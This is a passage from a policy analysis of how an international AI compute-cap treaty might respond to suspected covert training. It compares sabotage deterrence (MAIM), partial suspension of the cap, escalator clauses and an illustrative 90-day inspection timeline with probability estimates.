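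Unlike exit, an attack takes chips only from the suspect and leaves the cap in force for everyone else. The main weakness is the standard of proof. The article requires "credible evidence" without defining it, and one government can act on its own judgement without a vote. In the example above, nearly one in four attacks launched after two independent alarms would hit an innocent country.

The draft also lowers the burden of proof by assuming that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. This is understandable, since nobody can inspect a government's intentions and the training may be dangerous whatever its purpose. But the United States proved that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty and was still probably wrong about the radar's purpose. That mistake was less dangerous because Washington responded with diplomacy.

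MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as examples of how states deal with countries that pursue a forbidden technology. Opponents have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and much of the world imposed sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT. These are weak precedents for an AI treaty. North Korea built its weapons anyway. The United States and China, the countries most likely to be able to hide a large AI project, are also far more powerful, and a military strike on either could start a nuclear war.

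### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance even without a treaty, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain a monopoly on advanced AI would spy on the project and then sabotage it, and in dire circumstances might resort to open hostilities. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. They think data centres are easy targets because owners cannot currently protect above-ground buildings from hypersonic missiles, and building underground would raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

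A government that relied on the threat of sabotage would not have to give notice or release its rival from a treaty. It could also make the threat while remaining a party, though carrying it out would raise the same legal problems as a protective action.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter states from building it. It finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a project. It also expects deterrence to be unstable because the stakes are immense and each side knows little about the other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes.

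A treaty could remove some of these difficulties. A compute cap is a clearer line than "trying to gain a monopoly", and inspectors would know what was happening in registered data centres. But a state cannot sabotage a hidden data centre until it has found it, so the threat of sabotage is least convincing against covert training.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection, that the threat works only if the important governments already believe in it. A leader who did not understand that a large training run would provoke an attack would not be deterred. The paper also predicts that a deterrence regime would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making AI easier to build. It acknowledges that a race without deterrence could also lead to escalation.

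Critics also dispute whether the threat is legitimate. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a state seeking total dominance is the one being coercive, and that threatening its project is self-defence. This reply is persuasive if the rival is seeking total dominance. It does not justify attacking a country because of a false alarm, or because the country exceeded a treaty limit for a modest purpose.

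### Suspending the cap or raising it

For a party that could prove a covert training run, partial suspension would be much better than exit. It could use the rule on material breach to suspend the compute cap but keep the inspections and the chip register. In a treaty between two states, this would also free the violator from the cap, though its registered chips would still be under inspection. In a treaty with many parties, the violator would still be bound by the cap toward the parties that had not suspended it.

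An escalator clause could provide a more limited response than withdrawal. Suppose the treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations and lets parties go up to 10²⁵ for six months if the agency confirms a violation or a suspect refuses inspection. Parties that admit inspectors could use the higher limit, but the suspect could not. Such a clause would correct two faults in the naval clause of 1938, which required evidence that nobody could obtain and set no date for returning to the old limit.

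Choosing how much to raise the limit would be difficult. In 100 days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the raised limit in the example, and 100,000 could perform about 4 × 10²⁶. Since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot exclude hidden clusters anywhere in this range, a rise meant to match the cheating could be wrong by a factor of ten. The British and Americans made a similar error when they underestimated Japan's battleships. A larger rise would make a false accusation more damaging.

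The clause also suits some treaties better than others. If the cap exists to preserve a balance between rivals, a matching rise restores it. But if the parties set the cap at the point above which they think any model might be catastrophic, raising it would let several countries take the risk that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Those parties would do better to concentrate on finding and closing the secret project.

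### From first alarm to final decision

The timeline below is an illustration, not a proposal from any treaty draft. Its deadlines for answers and site access come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and its probabilities come from the earlier example. The other dates are invented. The last column shows the number of operations that 10,000 hidden H100s could have performed since the first alarm if nobody stopped them, divided by the 10²⁴ operations allowed in one training run.

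| Day | Step | Chance of cheating | Hidden computing, as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A first alarm. The accuser notifies the suspect and the agency. | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | The suspect must have acknowledged the notice, for which it has 36 hours. | 30% | 1 |
| 5 | The suspect must explain what the accuser has seen. | Depends on the answer | 2 |
| 10 | A second, independent alarm. The agency calls an inspection. | 77% | 4 |
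| 11 | The suspect must admit inspectors, and computing at the site stops. | 77% | 5 |
| 30 | The agency reports. If it confirms a violation, or the suspect has refused access, the other parties may use a higher cap for six months. | 96% after a refusal, higher after a confirmed violation | 13 |
| 60 | The agency checks whether the suspect has closed the project and surrendered the chips. | – | 26 |
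| 90 | The parties restore the old cap, or any of them may leave on 30 days' notice. | – | 39 |

Silence would be more informative than Japan's was in 1938, because a party that has promised to answer and to admit inspectors has less excuse for refusing. In the table, a refusal counts as a third alarm, and a guilty state is assumed to refuse 80% of the time and an innocent one 10%. If the treaty protected commercial and military secrets poorly, innocent states would refuse more often, and a refusal would be weaker evidence of guilt.

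The accuser also needs a way to show its evidence without exposing its sources. It could give the full file to a small panel of experts approved in advance by both sides. The panel would tell the agency only whether the evidence justified an inspection and where to look. Inspectors would then collect their own evidence, such as chip serial numbers and computer records, which the agency could show to the other parties. The final decision would rest on what the inspectors found, so the accuser would never have to publish its intelligence.

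Even the location could reveal a source if only a few people knew about the site. The panel could reduce this risk by adding several innocent sites to the list, though that would use up inspections. The book's draft also requires both the accuser and the suspect to approve the inspectors. They would have to agree on names before any dispute began, or the suspect could keep objecting to inspectors until the timetable ran out.

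A country suspected of secret AI training must not be able to block the inspection. The book's draft requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection. Under the two-member council in MIRI's later version, either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. Under that rule, a two-member council could block an inspection only if both members objected.

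Inspectors might also find nothing. Suppose they would find evidence in 70% of real cases and would never accuse an innocent country. A clean inspection on day 11 would lower the estimated chance of cheating only from 77% to about 50%, because the inspectors might have gone to the wrong place. A second, equally reliable clean inspection would lower it to 23%, and a third to 8%. The agency should therefore keep looking after the first visit, and the other parties should not yet raise the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest that when findings are unclear, investigators start with questions, then focus their checks on the suspicious organisation or site, and then ask for more intrusive access.

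A 90-day process would be very fast for arms control. The United States left the INF Treaty eleven years after Russia first tested the disputed missile. But the process would still be slow compared with AI training, as the last column of the table shows. Most of its value comes from stopping the computers on day 11, which depends on the suspect letting inspectors in, because no agency could force its way into a data centre in the United States or China.

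A victim could therefore reach day 90 with two or three alarms, a refusal and no direct proof. It would have to compare its rival's hidden chips with the registered ones that an exit would release. If the hidden stock was probably small, the victim would do better to stay, use the higher cap and keep control of chip sales. If the hidden stock was large or the secret model was already powerful, leaving on 30 days' notice might be worth the loss of the treaty.
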